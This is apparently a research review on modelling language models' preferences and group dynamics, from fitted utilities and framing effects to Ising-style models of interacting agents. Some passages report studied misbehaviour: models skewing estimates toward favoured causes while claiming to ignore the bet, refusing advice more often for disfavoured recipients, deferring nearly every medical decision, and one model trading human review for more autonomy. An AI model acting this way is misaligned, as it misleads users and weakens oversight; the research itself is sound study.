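The models in the seven-game experiment were small or dated by the end of 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated it on that year's leading models. Tests of other decisions give mixed results. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical decisions. Paraphrasing the case changed their decisions no more often than repeating the identical prompt did, while reversing the patient's values changed them often. But *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described the same odds as gains and as losses, and the type of recommendation changed in 33% of cases for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So leading models may handle paraphrases well but still react to a change of emphasis.

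The closest test on current models is by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They offered four models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. They rephrased the offer in 37 ways and added an irrelevant or uninformative sentence in 31 other variants, then estimated the sure amount that each model valued as much as the gamble. With the most extreme fifth of the variants excluded, this amount varied by at most 0.004 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and by about 0.9 for Claude Opus 5. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but these figures measure spread, so a larger number means less stability. The sure amounts increased in whole tokens, so the test could miss shifts of less than a token in a model that switches abruptly between the gamble and the sure amount.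 The test also used only one gamble, which makes it closer to a test of prompt robustness than of portability.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the stable models compute the average payoff, which doesn't change with the wording. Relying on the average can also make a model ignore things that matter. In one scenario, a model could choose to make a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 took a sure 14, explaining that it did not value autonomy for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a sure 34 because the gamble's average was 45. If x contains only the numbers, a parametric model fitted to Sol's choices extrapolates better than one fitted to Opus's, but many evaluators would prefer Opus's choice.

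GPT-5.6 Sol's attitude to risk was stable across wordings but changed when the sums were larger. It was neutral toward risk when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid the risk. A parametric model fitted only to its choices on small gambles would not predict this change, no matter how many wordings the data included.

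## Whether fitted preferences predict what a model does elsewhere

A choice model that holds under new wordings still predicts only choices. Much of the concern about fitted utilities rests on a further inference: if a language model ranks outcome A above outcome B when asked, it will act to bring about A when it gets the chance. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers implied different values for lives in different countries. That would matter far more if GPT-4o also did worse work for a charity in a country it ranked low. The inference needs several premises:

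- The ranking is stable, so that asking in another way, in a separate conversation, gives the same order.
- The language model connects the outcome to the task in front of it and treats its own behavior as affecting the outcome.
- It can change the behavior in question, for example by writing a better or worse essay.
- The ranking influences that behavior, and not only answers to questions about outcomes.
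- Nothing stronger, such as training to be helpful in every task, overrides the ranking.

Accurate prediction of held-out choices supports only the stability premise, and only partly, because the held-out choices answer the same kind of question.

### Preferred outcomes as a reward for good work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests the inference on seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The researchers fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices among four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals of various species, and enacting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome. Some pairs were easy, since saving 1,000 people is obviously better than saving one,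 but accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which don't come in such quantities.

Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. An essay prompt might ask for an argument in favor of bike lanes and add that if the essay won a competition, the sponsor would pay to save 60 giant pandas. A second prompt was identical except for the outcome, with one outcome taken from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes. They reached a verdict on 3,865 of 8,400 pairs, and the rest counted as ties.

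The researchers chose writing tasks because the test works only if a model can do better or worse at the task. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, telling the models to give their absolute best improved their writing but did not raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding.

| Comparison | Side counted | Win rate, ties excluded | 95% interval |
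|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | high-utility | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort, or none | effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | world-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Effort instructions clearly improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while high-utility outcomes did so in none. The interval is consistent with at most a small effect. At its upper end, a win rate of 53.6%, the high-utility text would win about 25% of all pairs and lose about 21%. High-utility outcomes also did no better than the standard prompt (a win rate of 48.6%). The effort instruction had easily beaten that prompt, so the models could have written better.

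The differences in utility between outcomes ranged from 0.3 to 4.2 units, but each extra unit multiplied the odds of winning by only 1.03 (interval 0.93 to 1.14). Too little difference in utility therefore seems unlikely to explain the result. The tenth of pairs with the largest differences did have a win rate of 57.3%. The post attributes this to policies, where the models seem to have written worse for those they ranked low rather than better for those they ranked high.

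The result for harmful outcomes fits that pattern. When winning would fund something like bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, the models wrote worse, even after the researchers removed refusals. The researchers treat this as a response that developers trained into the models, separate from the models' fitted preferences. That distinction is hard to maintain, since training presumably produced the fitted preferences too. A more cautious summary is that a very bad outcome can lower the quality of a model's work, while a preference between ordinary outcomes has no detectable effect on it.

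### Advice, refusals and estimates

Writing quality is only one kind of behavior. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) compared several kinds in five anonymized leading models. Each model chose between all pairs of 72 potential donation recipients and separately ranked 36 of them. The rankings from the two methods had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, which is good evidence that the preferences are stable.

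In new conversations, the models advised a user on where to donate. Their advice on pairs of recipients correlated with the original preferences at 0.94 to 0.98, and their suggested divisions of $100,000 at 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing, calling the choice a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals involving the most favored quarter of recipients and 51–61% of those involving the least favored quarter.

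The advice result is less surprising than the correlations make it seem, because recommending a recipient is nearly the same task as naming a preferred one. The pairwise prompt also said that the decision was subjective, which may have led the models to use their own ranking. The advice still matters, because a user who follows it gives money to whichever charity the model favors.

The link mostly disappeared when the behavior was less like the original question. The models answered 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages and were told that correct answers would earn money for one of the recipients. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues found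 no effect on tasks that required web searches or computer hacking, but they used only ten recipients for those tasks and could have missed a small effect.

Estimates without an obvious right answer are easier to influence. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet: an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side to a bad one. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. The measure of bias is

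bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so about 90% of their estimates fell on the good side of the threshold. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, with 58% of its estimates on the good side. In their reasoning, Claude models often kept revising an estimate until it crossed the threshold, while writing that they were ignoring the bet.

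This contradicts the writing experiment less directly than it seems to, because the bet contrasts a good cause with a bad one rather than two outcomes from a fitted ranking, and the prompt shows exactly which answers lead to the good cause. Another test in *Value Leakage* comes closer to a ranking. Models stated how much they liked various leisure activities, and in separate conversations they had to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had said they liked more. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient. Preferences can therefore affect some actions, but a utility scale alone does not show which ones.

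### Separating values from planning and mistakes

A failed prediction may also come from the step between values and actions. A player who contributes nothing to a shared pool may be selfish, or may not have thought about the next round. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to distinguish these explanations with a formula they call the Preference-Behavior Model. Its utility function is

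U = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − q|X − Y| + eE] / 10

Here X is the agent's own money, Y its partner's money and E an environmental outcome. The weights m, q and e express concern for money, inequality and the environment, and m + |q| + e = 1. Altruism, a, is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. Five more parameters describe how utility turns into action:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
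| Discount factor δ | how much weight later consequences get, from 0 to 1 |
| One-step planning ω | the probability of considering only the current round |
| Precision β | how closely choices follow the calculated values |
| Repetition b | the pull toward repeating the previous action |
| Lapse rate ε | the probability of choosing at random |

For each possible action, the model calculates one value that includes later rounds, discounted by δ, and another that includes only the current round. It turns each set of values into choice probabilities proportional to

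e^(β × value + b if the action repeats the previous one)

If two new actions differ in value by 0.1 and β is 20, the better one is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to be chosen. The model then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving weight ω to the one-round version, and mixes in a random choice with weight ε.

A small public goods game shows why the separation matters. Suppose each token an agent contributes returns 0.4 tokens to the agent and gives its partner 0.8. In the last round, contributing a token then costs the agent 0.6. If the agent cares only about the two players' payoffs, contributing raises its utility when a is above 0.43, so an agent with a = 0.5 should contribute everything and one with a = 0 should contribute nothing.

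Suppose one round remains after this one, and the partner will copy the agent's current contribution. Contributing a token now costs the agent 0.6, but the partner's copied token brings it 0.8 in the next round, a gain of 0.2. The partner also gains 0.2, so a far-sighted agent should contribute however altruistic it is. If a language model contributes nothing, no value of a can explain it, but one-step planning or discounting can. A selfish agent contributes only if 0.8δ is greater than 0.6, which means δ must be above 0.75.

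Abels and colleagues fitted the utility function to choices by Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games of one to five rounds, each against a scripted partner whose rule was stated in the prompt. The games were a public goods game, a collective-risk game, in which low joint contributions may trigger a loss, and a common-pool game, in which too much extraction can exhaust a shared resource. They varied the stakes, partners and starting money across 500 scenarios per game. They also fitted the same function to choices in 15 standard or newly designed preference tests, such as dividing money with a passive recipient or paying to retire emission permits.

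Without instructions about what to value, all three language models put about equal weight on their own money and the other person's in the preference tests, but their altruism was close to zero in every game. The environmental weight was also much lower in the games, and close to zero in the common-pool game. Differences in planning cannot fully explain the gap, because it persisted in the final round, where there is nothing left to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the language model earned more for itself in that round than the fit from the preference tests predicted.

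Part of the gap may come from how the tests describe outcomes. The preference tests involve a passive recipient and recognizable environmental causes, while the games involve an active partner and abstract environmental units. Each game also uses only one wording, so the fitted weights might change under another.

The researchers then gave the language models 24 profiles, such as caring only about the environment or caring equally about one's own money and the partner's. Fitted weights now correlated with the intended ones at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the preference tests. The fits recovered broad differences between profiles better than exact weights. For profiles with an intended environmental weight of 1, the average fitted weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and only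 0.42 in the common-pool game.

Parameters fitted to one game also helped predict choices in another. Abels and colleagues carried over all the parameters without refitting and recalculated the action values under the new game's rules. They compared the predictions with those of a perfect planner that had the preferences stated in the profile. The transferred fits predicted the actual choice at least as often as this benchmark in most comparisons, including every transfer into the collective-risk game. They did slightly worse for Qwen in the common-pool game and for Muse when the fit went from the common-pool game to the public goods game. The collective-risk game was the best source for predicting the other two, perhaps because it combines a personal cost of contributing, as in the public goods game, with the risk of a shared loss, as in the common-pool game.

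The transferred fits also gave the actual choices higher probabilities than the benchmark did in every comparison, but this was an easy test. The benchmark put almost all of its probability on one action each time, so each mistake incurred a large penalty. These transfer results come only from models with assigned profiles, whereas the final-round test of the preference tests used models without profiles. The clearest direct comparison is between fitted weights across profiles. For concern about money and the environment, a game's weights generally agreed better with those from another game than with those from the preference tests.

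### Costs inferred from medical decisions

In medicine, a language model's values show in how it weighs one kind of error against another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. Each model estimated the probability of illness in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the patient as ill or not ill, or deferred the decision. They fitted a logit model to each language model's decisions to estimate how heavily it weighed false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals.

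Suppose the probability of illness is 20%, and the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing illness, 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the penalty for deferring were 0.9 instead, the model should diagnose illness.

Yamin and colleagues also asked each model what costs it would use. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the lowest-cost option under each set of costs.

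| Language model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

Stated costs described the decisions poorly, but fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match those same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some medical areas, and a very low deferral cost is enough to reproduce that.

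A harder test is to predict what happens when the prompt changes. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and predicted the resulting improvement by replacing the fitted costs with the instructed ones. Predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56. Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.91, but a forecaster couldn't do this in advance because it requires the decisions being predicted. The increase suggests that many of the prediction errors arose because the models only partly adopted the instructed costs.

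Putting the true probability of illness in the prompt should change the models' beliefs but not their costs. With the costs held fixed, predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. Refitting the costs raised the correlation to 0.75. The added probability had made the models defer less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The fitted costs therefore did not stay the same when the models received better information.

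### Three readings of the gap

Fitted preferences reflect something stable that carries over at least to tasks in which the model recommends one of the things it has ranked. Slama and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between preferences and advice, even though they measured the two in separate conversations. The separation matters because Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that when a model's description of itself matches its behavior in the same conversation, some of the match comes from the shared context. They also found that giving the model a persona made its descriptions more stable across conversations but did not make them better predictors of its behavior. These results, the difference between preference tests and games, and the shift in medical costs support a more skeptical view, that the preferences are not real and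 the fits only summarize answers to an artificial question.

The preferences may also be real but not motivate effort, which fits the writing experiment well. Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons this could happen. Training for helpfulness may outweigh the preferences, so they could reappear where that training is weaker. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data, enough to produce a ranking but not to guide a plan. Neither experiment separates these explanations. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* concludes that preferences of this kind are probably not a safety concern, even if they look misaligned. That goes too far, because biased advice and estimates can mislead users without any extra effort by the model.

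The remaining possibility is that the models did not believe the outcomes were real. A commenter on the post raised this objection, since few real essay prompts come with a sponsor who will save pandas. The author replied that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion. But the change in writing is not strong evidence of belief, because a model trained to avoid helping with bioweapons might write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes anyone will fund them.

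The giraffe experiment suggests that whether a model believes the scenario affects its estimates, since adding a note that the prompt was an evaluation reduced the bias on average. But most models recognized the bet as an attempt to manipulate them, and many gave biased estimates anyway. The writing experiment did not vary how believable its outcomes were, so it cannot separate disbelief from a lack of motivation. Of the three readings, I find the lack of motivation the most plausible for ordinary outcomes in writing tasks, because the models usually seemed to accept the scenario.

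## Models of groups of interacting agents

In Abels and colleagues' games, each language model played against a scripted partner. When the partner is another language model, each agent's answer becomes part of the other's prompt, so an accurate formula for one agent does not directly give the behavior of the group. Models of groups therefore take a response function, the probability that an agent acts in a certain way given what the agents around it are doing, and apply it to every agent at once.

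### From one agent to a group

Suppose each agent in a large group takes position +1 or −1 on some question and sees only the group's average position, m. If 70% of the agents are at +1, m is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The Ising rule then gives the logit for choosing +1 as

logit = 2(Jm + h)

where J is the coupling and h is the field. The factor of 2 is a convention from physics that only changes the units of J and h. If p is the resulting probability of choosing +1, the agent's expected position is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. With x = Jm + h, the logistic function turns this into

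2p − 1 = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)) = tanh(x)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. In a large group, chance differences between agents average out, so the next average position is tanh(Jm + h). The group stops changing when the next average equals the current one:

m = tanh(Jm + h)

This is the mean-field equation. Suppose first that the agents have no bias, so h = 0. An even split (m = 0) always solves the equation, but the split may not last. When m is small, tanh(Jm) is close to Jm, so each round multiplies a small majority by about J. With J = 0.8, an average of 0.5 shrinks to 0.38, 0.29, 0.23 and so on toward zero. With J = 1.5, an average of 0.1 grows to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.32, and settles at 0.86, which means that 93% of the agents are on one side. Unbiased agents can therefore turn a chance lead into a lasting majority only if the coupling J is above 1.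 The majority is modest just above that threshold. With J = 1.1, a quarter of the agents remain on the other side.

A field can produce a majority at any coupling. With J = 0.2 and h = 1.11, the solution is again 0.86, although the agents hardly influence one another. A single snapshot of a group that mostly agrees is therefore not enough to estimate the coupling and the field separately. With a field and strong coupling, the outcome also depends on where the group starts. With J = 1.5 and h = 0.1, the group can settle at 0.89 or at −0.80, and it stays on the side opposite the field if it starts far enough on that side.

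### Measuring the coupling and the field

To separate the two numbers, researchers need to see how agents answer when their neighbors take different positions. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, from May 2026, placed copies of a small language model on a square grid. Each agent read the yes-or-no states of its four neighbors and answered which state it would like to have. Counting yes as +1 and no as −1, the neighbors' sum k can be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The study calculated the share of yes answers for each sum, converted the shares to logits and fitted the straight line

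logit = 2(h + Jk)

Suppose the logit is 2 when the neighbors are evenly split and 4 when all four say yes. The field is half the first value, or 1. The slope is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5, and the coupling is half the slope, or 0.25.

The field was much larger than the coupling in all three models tested. Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest coupling, about 0.35 at the lowest sampling temperature, but its field was about 2.8. With these values, an agent surrounded by four "no" neighbors would still answer "yes" 94% of the time. Phi-4-mini's coupling was about zero at every temperature. At low temperatures the groups agreed almost completely, mainly because every copy of a model preferred the same word.

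The paper divides the field by the coupling and concludes that bias outweighs influence in Llama by a factor of eight. This overstates the gap because the coupling multiplies a sum over four neighbors. When all four agree, their combined influence is 1.4, half the size of the field. The paper also suggests that agreement would be good evidence for an answer if influence were stronger than bias. But agents that copy one another don't provide independent evidence either, unless they also share their reasons.

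On the grid, the mean-field equation underestimates the coupling needed for consensus without a bias. With four neighbors per agent, the equation becomes m = tanh(4Jm + h), which puts the threshold at J = 0.25. The exact solution for an Ising grid puts it at 0.44. The mean-field threshold is too low because the equation averages over the whole group and so ignores the clusters that neighboring agents form. Llama's coupling of 0.35 falls between the two thresholds, so the mean-field equation would wrongly predict that Llama agents could reach consensus without a bias.

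A match between a whole group and the Ising model can also be a coincidence. In the exact Ising model, the peak of a standard measure of fluctuations in the average position grows as the grid's side length to the power 1.75. The measured exponent for Phi-4-mini was 1.75 ± 0.13, but its agents hardly responded to their neighbors, so the Ising mechanism could not have produced the match. The study attributes it to how abruptly Phi's bias fades as the sampling temperature rises.

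The three models were small and were given nothing to reason about, and preliminary runs with other prompts greatly changed the balance between coupling and field. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) used richer conversations. Pairs of agents argued for five rounds about one of 12 statements, on subjects from climate change to pizza and sushi, and the researchers measured each agent's opinion after every round. Their formula splits each change of opinion into a pull toward the partner, a pull toward the language model's default view of the topic, a tendency to agree with any statement, and a pull toward the opening speaker's position.

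The default view had the largest effect in most of the six models. In GPT-4o and Grok, the two most capable, the partner's influence tended to be larger. In Llama, the tendency to agree with any statement was about as strong as either of these effects. The dominance of bias on the grid is therefore partly specific to small models and bare prompts.

### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied choices with no reason to prefer either option. One agent at a time saw a list of all the other agents' opinions and chose its own. In groups of 50, nine of the ten language models tested followed the formula

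P(+1) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

This is the response function above with no field and with β, the "majority force", as the coupling. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception and tended to go against small majorities.

A majority force β above 1 produces a majority but not necessarily full agreement. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at a time. This number falls below one only when β exceeds (ln N)/2, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. When β is between 1 and (ln N)/2, the group leans one way but is rarely unanimous.

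For most models, the majority force also fell as the group grew. The critical group size, at which the force drops below (ln N)/2, was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with the roughly 200 relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is loose because people in a group of 200 do not read a complete list of everyone else's opinions before choosing.

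A later experiment in Itkin's *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) suggests that the limit comes from reading the list of agents' opinions. Itkin repeated the measurement with six models, most of them newer. GPT-4o's majority force again fell with group size, but the decline disappeared when the prompt stated how many agents held each opinion. Two reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, showed no decline even without the count. Itkin's critical size for GPT-4o is about 900, which does not contradict the earlier figure of 80 because Itkin uses a different definition, the group size at which the majority force falls below 1.

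### When agents meet in pairs

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that a larger group had a different effect in a naming game where agents never saw the whole group. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, gaining 100 points if the words match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, so there are 1,365 possible memories, including the shorter ones early in the game. The researchers recorded each language model's probability of choosing each word for every memory, then simulated large groups by drawing agents' choices from these probabilities.

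In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen a single agent's preference, reverse it, or create one where there had been none. GPT-4o, for example, had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% across four increasing simulated group sizes. For Llama, the preference between "straight" and "gay" reversed only in groups of six or more.

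A group can develop a preference that its agents don't show in their first choice, because that choice is only one entry in the table. Suppose an agent picks A or B equally often at first but, after a failed match, switches from B to A more readily than from A to B. A test of its first choice would find no bias, yet failed matches would push the group toward A. Early luck can outweigh this push in small groups but averages out in large ones, which makes the result more predictable. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the language model and the words.

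Flint and colleagues also derived a mean-field equation, which tracks the share of agents with each memory instead of a single average. It usually has two solutions, one for consensus on each word. Sometimes only one is stable. When both are, the starting point determines which one the group reaches, as in the example with J = 1.5 and h = 0.1. For two word pairs, large groups of Llama agents often failed to reach consensus. Flint and colleagues explained this with the equation, in which neither consensus was firmly stable.

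De Marzo's agents thus had more difficulty agreeing in larger groups, while Flint's became more certain to agree on a particular word. A larger group lengthens the prompt in De Marzo's setup, but in Flint's an agent's prompt looks the same whether the group has ten members or 10,000.

### Groups that exchange arguments

The agents in these studies mostly read counts or single words. In *Physics of Agents*, El and colleagues had agents exchange short messages that gave reasons. Groups of 32 agents discussed either a political statement or a mathematics problem with two possible answers. Each agent had its own expertise or personality, and each connection was either friendly or unfriendly. The agents read their messages in two separate inboxes and revised their opinions over eight rounds. El and colleagues ran every combination of four language models, 60 questions and ten networks four times,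 which gave 9,600 groups. Further experiments brought the total to over 10,000.

The simplest formula has one coupling:

logit = β × (friendly neighbors' positions − unfriendly neighbors' positions) + field

El and colleagues predict the field from numerical summaries of the agent's persona and the question, so they can apply the formula to questions that were not used to fit it. A second version lets friendly and unfriendly neighbors have different weights. They write it with three couplings, one for all connections, one for friendly connections and one for unfriendly ones, but acknowledge that the data determine only two combinations of them.

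The table shows balanced accuracy on questions not used to fit the formula. Chance is 50%. One-step predictions start from the actual opinions in the previous round. Rollouts start from the initial opinions and feed the formula's predictions back into it. The last column gives the best of three simple baselines: repeating the initial opinion, ignoring all interaction, or using only the group's average opinion.

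| Language model and topic | One coupling, one step | Three couplings, one step | Three couplings, rollout | Best baseline, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, politics | 77.6 | 86.0 | 76.2 | 64.5 |
| Gemma 3n, politics | 62.3 | 75.4 | 67.8 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, politics | 64.5 | 81.2 | 70.8 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, politics | 53.9 | 82.4 | 68.4 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 70.1 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 55.6 |
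| Gemma 3n, mathematics | 59.7 | 80.5 | 68.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, mathematics | 50.6 | 86.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 50.9 | 77.3 | 62.8 | 61.2 |

With one coupling, the predictions for Llama, and for Qwen on mathematics, were close to chance. The one-coupling formula assumes that an unfriendly neighbor pushes an agent away as strongly as a friendly one pulls it in. In the fits, unfriendly neighbors usually pulled too, but less strongly. For Llama on mathematics, the weights were 1.94 for a friendly neighbor and 0.36 for an unfriendly one. If two friendly and three unfriendly neighbors all say yes, the one-coupling formula gives 2 − 3 = −1, a push toward no. The formula with separate weights gives 2 × 1.94 + 3 × 0.36 = 4.96, a strong push toward yes.

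Across all tests of this kind, accuracy with three couplings was 75–86% for one step and 61–77% in rollouts. The one-step results were far above the baselines. In rollouts, the lead over the best baseline was 12 or 13 points for GPT-4o-mini but less than two points for Gemma and Llama on mathematics. Errors accumulate in rollouts because a wrong prediction in one round becomes an input to the next.

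For GPT-4o-mini agents, the formula fitted to random connections transferred to three other kinds of network, including square and triangular grids. One-step accuracy was between 85% and 98%, and rollout accuracy was between 60% and 89%. The lowest rollout accuracy came from mathematics problems on the triangular grid, where the average-opinion baseline reached 57%. Another test used a group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On held-out questions, one-step accuracy was 82% for politics and 80% for mathematics, and rollout accuracy was 70% and 67%. The researchers apparently refitted the parameters for this group, so the result supports using the same form of equation for larger, mixed groups of newer models, but does not show that the old parameter values still work.

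### The right mix of outcomes from the wrong individuals

El and colleagues also sorted the groups by outcome, such as keeping the initial majority, overturning it or remaining split. When they used the fitted formula to simulate groups starting from the real initial opinions, the share with each outcome differed from the real share by about three percentage points on average for mathematics and five for politics, and by ten at most. However, simulated agents were more likely than real ones to switch sides repeatedly.

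The two findings are compatible because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the formula wrongly moves four agents from yes to no and four others from no to yes, the group's average is still correct. A user could therefore rely on such a simulation to estimate how many of 1,000 groups will end up divided, but not to predict which agents will keep their answers. The formula may also assign the wrong outcomes to individual groups even when the overall mix of outcomes is correct. Real groups often ended differently when the researchers repeated a discussion with the same agents, question and network, so part of each outcome is chance.

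On mathematics problems, groups became more accurate as they talked. El and colleagues fitted separate couplings for neighbors with right and wrong answers, and found that friendly neighbors with the right answer had more influence in all four language models (2.29 compared with 1.98 for GPT-4o-mini, before adding the shared coupling). This may be because correct neighbors write better arguments, which the formula does not account for, rather than because agents recognize who is right.

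### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

Many models of groups assume that an agent responds to the fraction of its contacts who have done something. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested this assumption with agents run by Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent saw a political post and the number of accounts it followed that supported the post, then decided whether to share it. The researchers repeated the question 200 times for each combination of sharing contacts and total contacts, with up to 155 contacts, which took about two million queries per post.

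When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post when roughly 30% of their contacts had, while agents with 152 contacts reached that point at about 10%.

To predict how far a post spreads, Baumann and Starnini first account for repeated exposure, since an agent that declines gets another chance whenever more of its contacts share. If the sharing probabilities with one, two and three sharing contacts are 10%, 20% and 40%, the probability of having shared by the third exposure is

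1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 57%

They then solve an equation similar to the mean-field one for the probability that a randomly chosen contact has shared, using a separate response for each number of contacts. For comparison, they average the measured responses into a single curve that depends only on the fraction. They check both predictions against networks of 1,000 live agents.

The single curve usually predicted too much sharing. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, it predicted that a post would spread widely from almost any starting number of sharers, whereas the response measured by number of contacts gave a tipping point of 4% to 13% of agents, depending on the post. Averaged over starting numbers, the single curve's error in the final proportion of agents sharing the post was 17 to 38 percentage points. Part of this error came from the choice of average, which gave every number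 of contacts equal weight, so agents with ten or more contacts had 94% of the weight but made up 11% of the network. Weighting each number of contacts by how common it was did not remove the error.

The single average curve can also underestimate sharing. On a sparse network, where most agents have few contacts, it failed to predict a large cascade for a post supporting gun ownership. An agent with three contacts shared this post 82% of the time when one of them had shared it, but the curve predicted 45%. One correction factor for the network therefore can't fix a model that uses only the fraction of contacts who shared. The error disappears only when every agent has the same number of contacts. A response measured in one large group, as De Marzo and colleagues measured it, usually gave even worse predictions than the average curve.

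### When agreement is expected

The predictions based on the number of contacts closely matched the live agents, including the tipping points. Baumann and Starnini point out that this is expected. Their agents have no memory, and each prompt contains only the post and the two numbers, so the measured probabilities describe the agents completely. Replacing an agent with a random draw from those probabilities leaves the process essentially unchanged. The match confirms that the measurements and the calculation were accurate, but it is weak evidence that groups of language models are predictable in general. The failure of the fraction-only curve is more informative, because the setup did not guarantee it.

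Flint and colleagues' simulations have the same built-in advantage, because their table covers every memory an agent can have. El and colleagues' formula ignores the text of the messages, so its success was not guaranteed. Its lower accuracy is a better indication of what a small formula can do when agents talk to each other.

Even the expected match was imperfect. A post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier among live agents than the measurements predicted, and on two networks the result was closer to the fraction-only curve. Sampling error in the 200 answers per case may partly explain this. Agents in use would also differ in persona, remember past exchanges and know who had shared a post. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such features to the measurement one at a time until predictions and simulations agree. That could soon require many more queries, since measuring just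 two numbers took two million.

### How error changes with group size

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* tries to predict when one average agent can replace a whole group. Itkin argues that the error from this substitution depends mainly on what the agents see. If they all see the same figure, such as a national inflation rate, the only error is sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the group size. A group 100 times as large therefore has a tenth of the error. If each agent misreads the figure independently, the mistakes should also average out. If whole communities share the same misreading, the error falls only with more communities, not with more agents in each. If agents respond to their own contacts, the error depends on the network.

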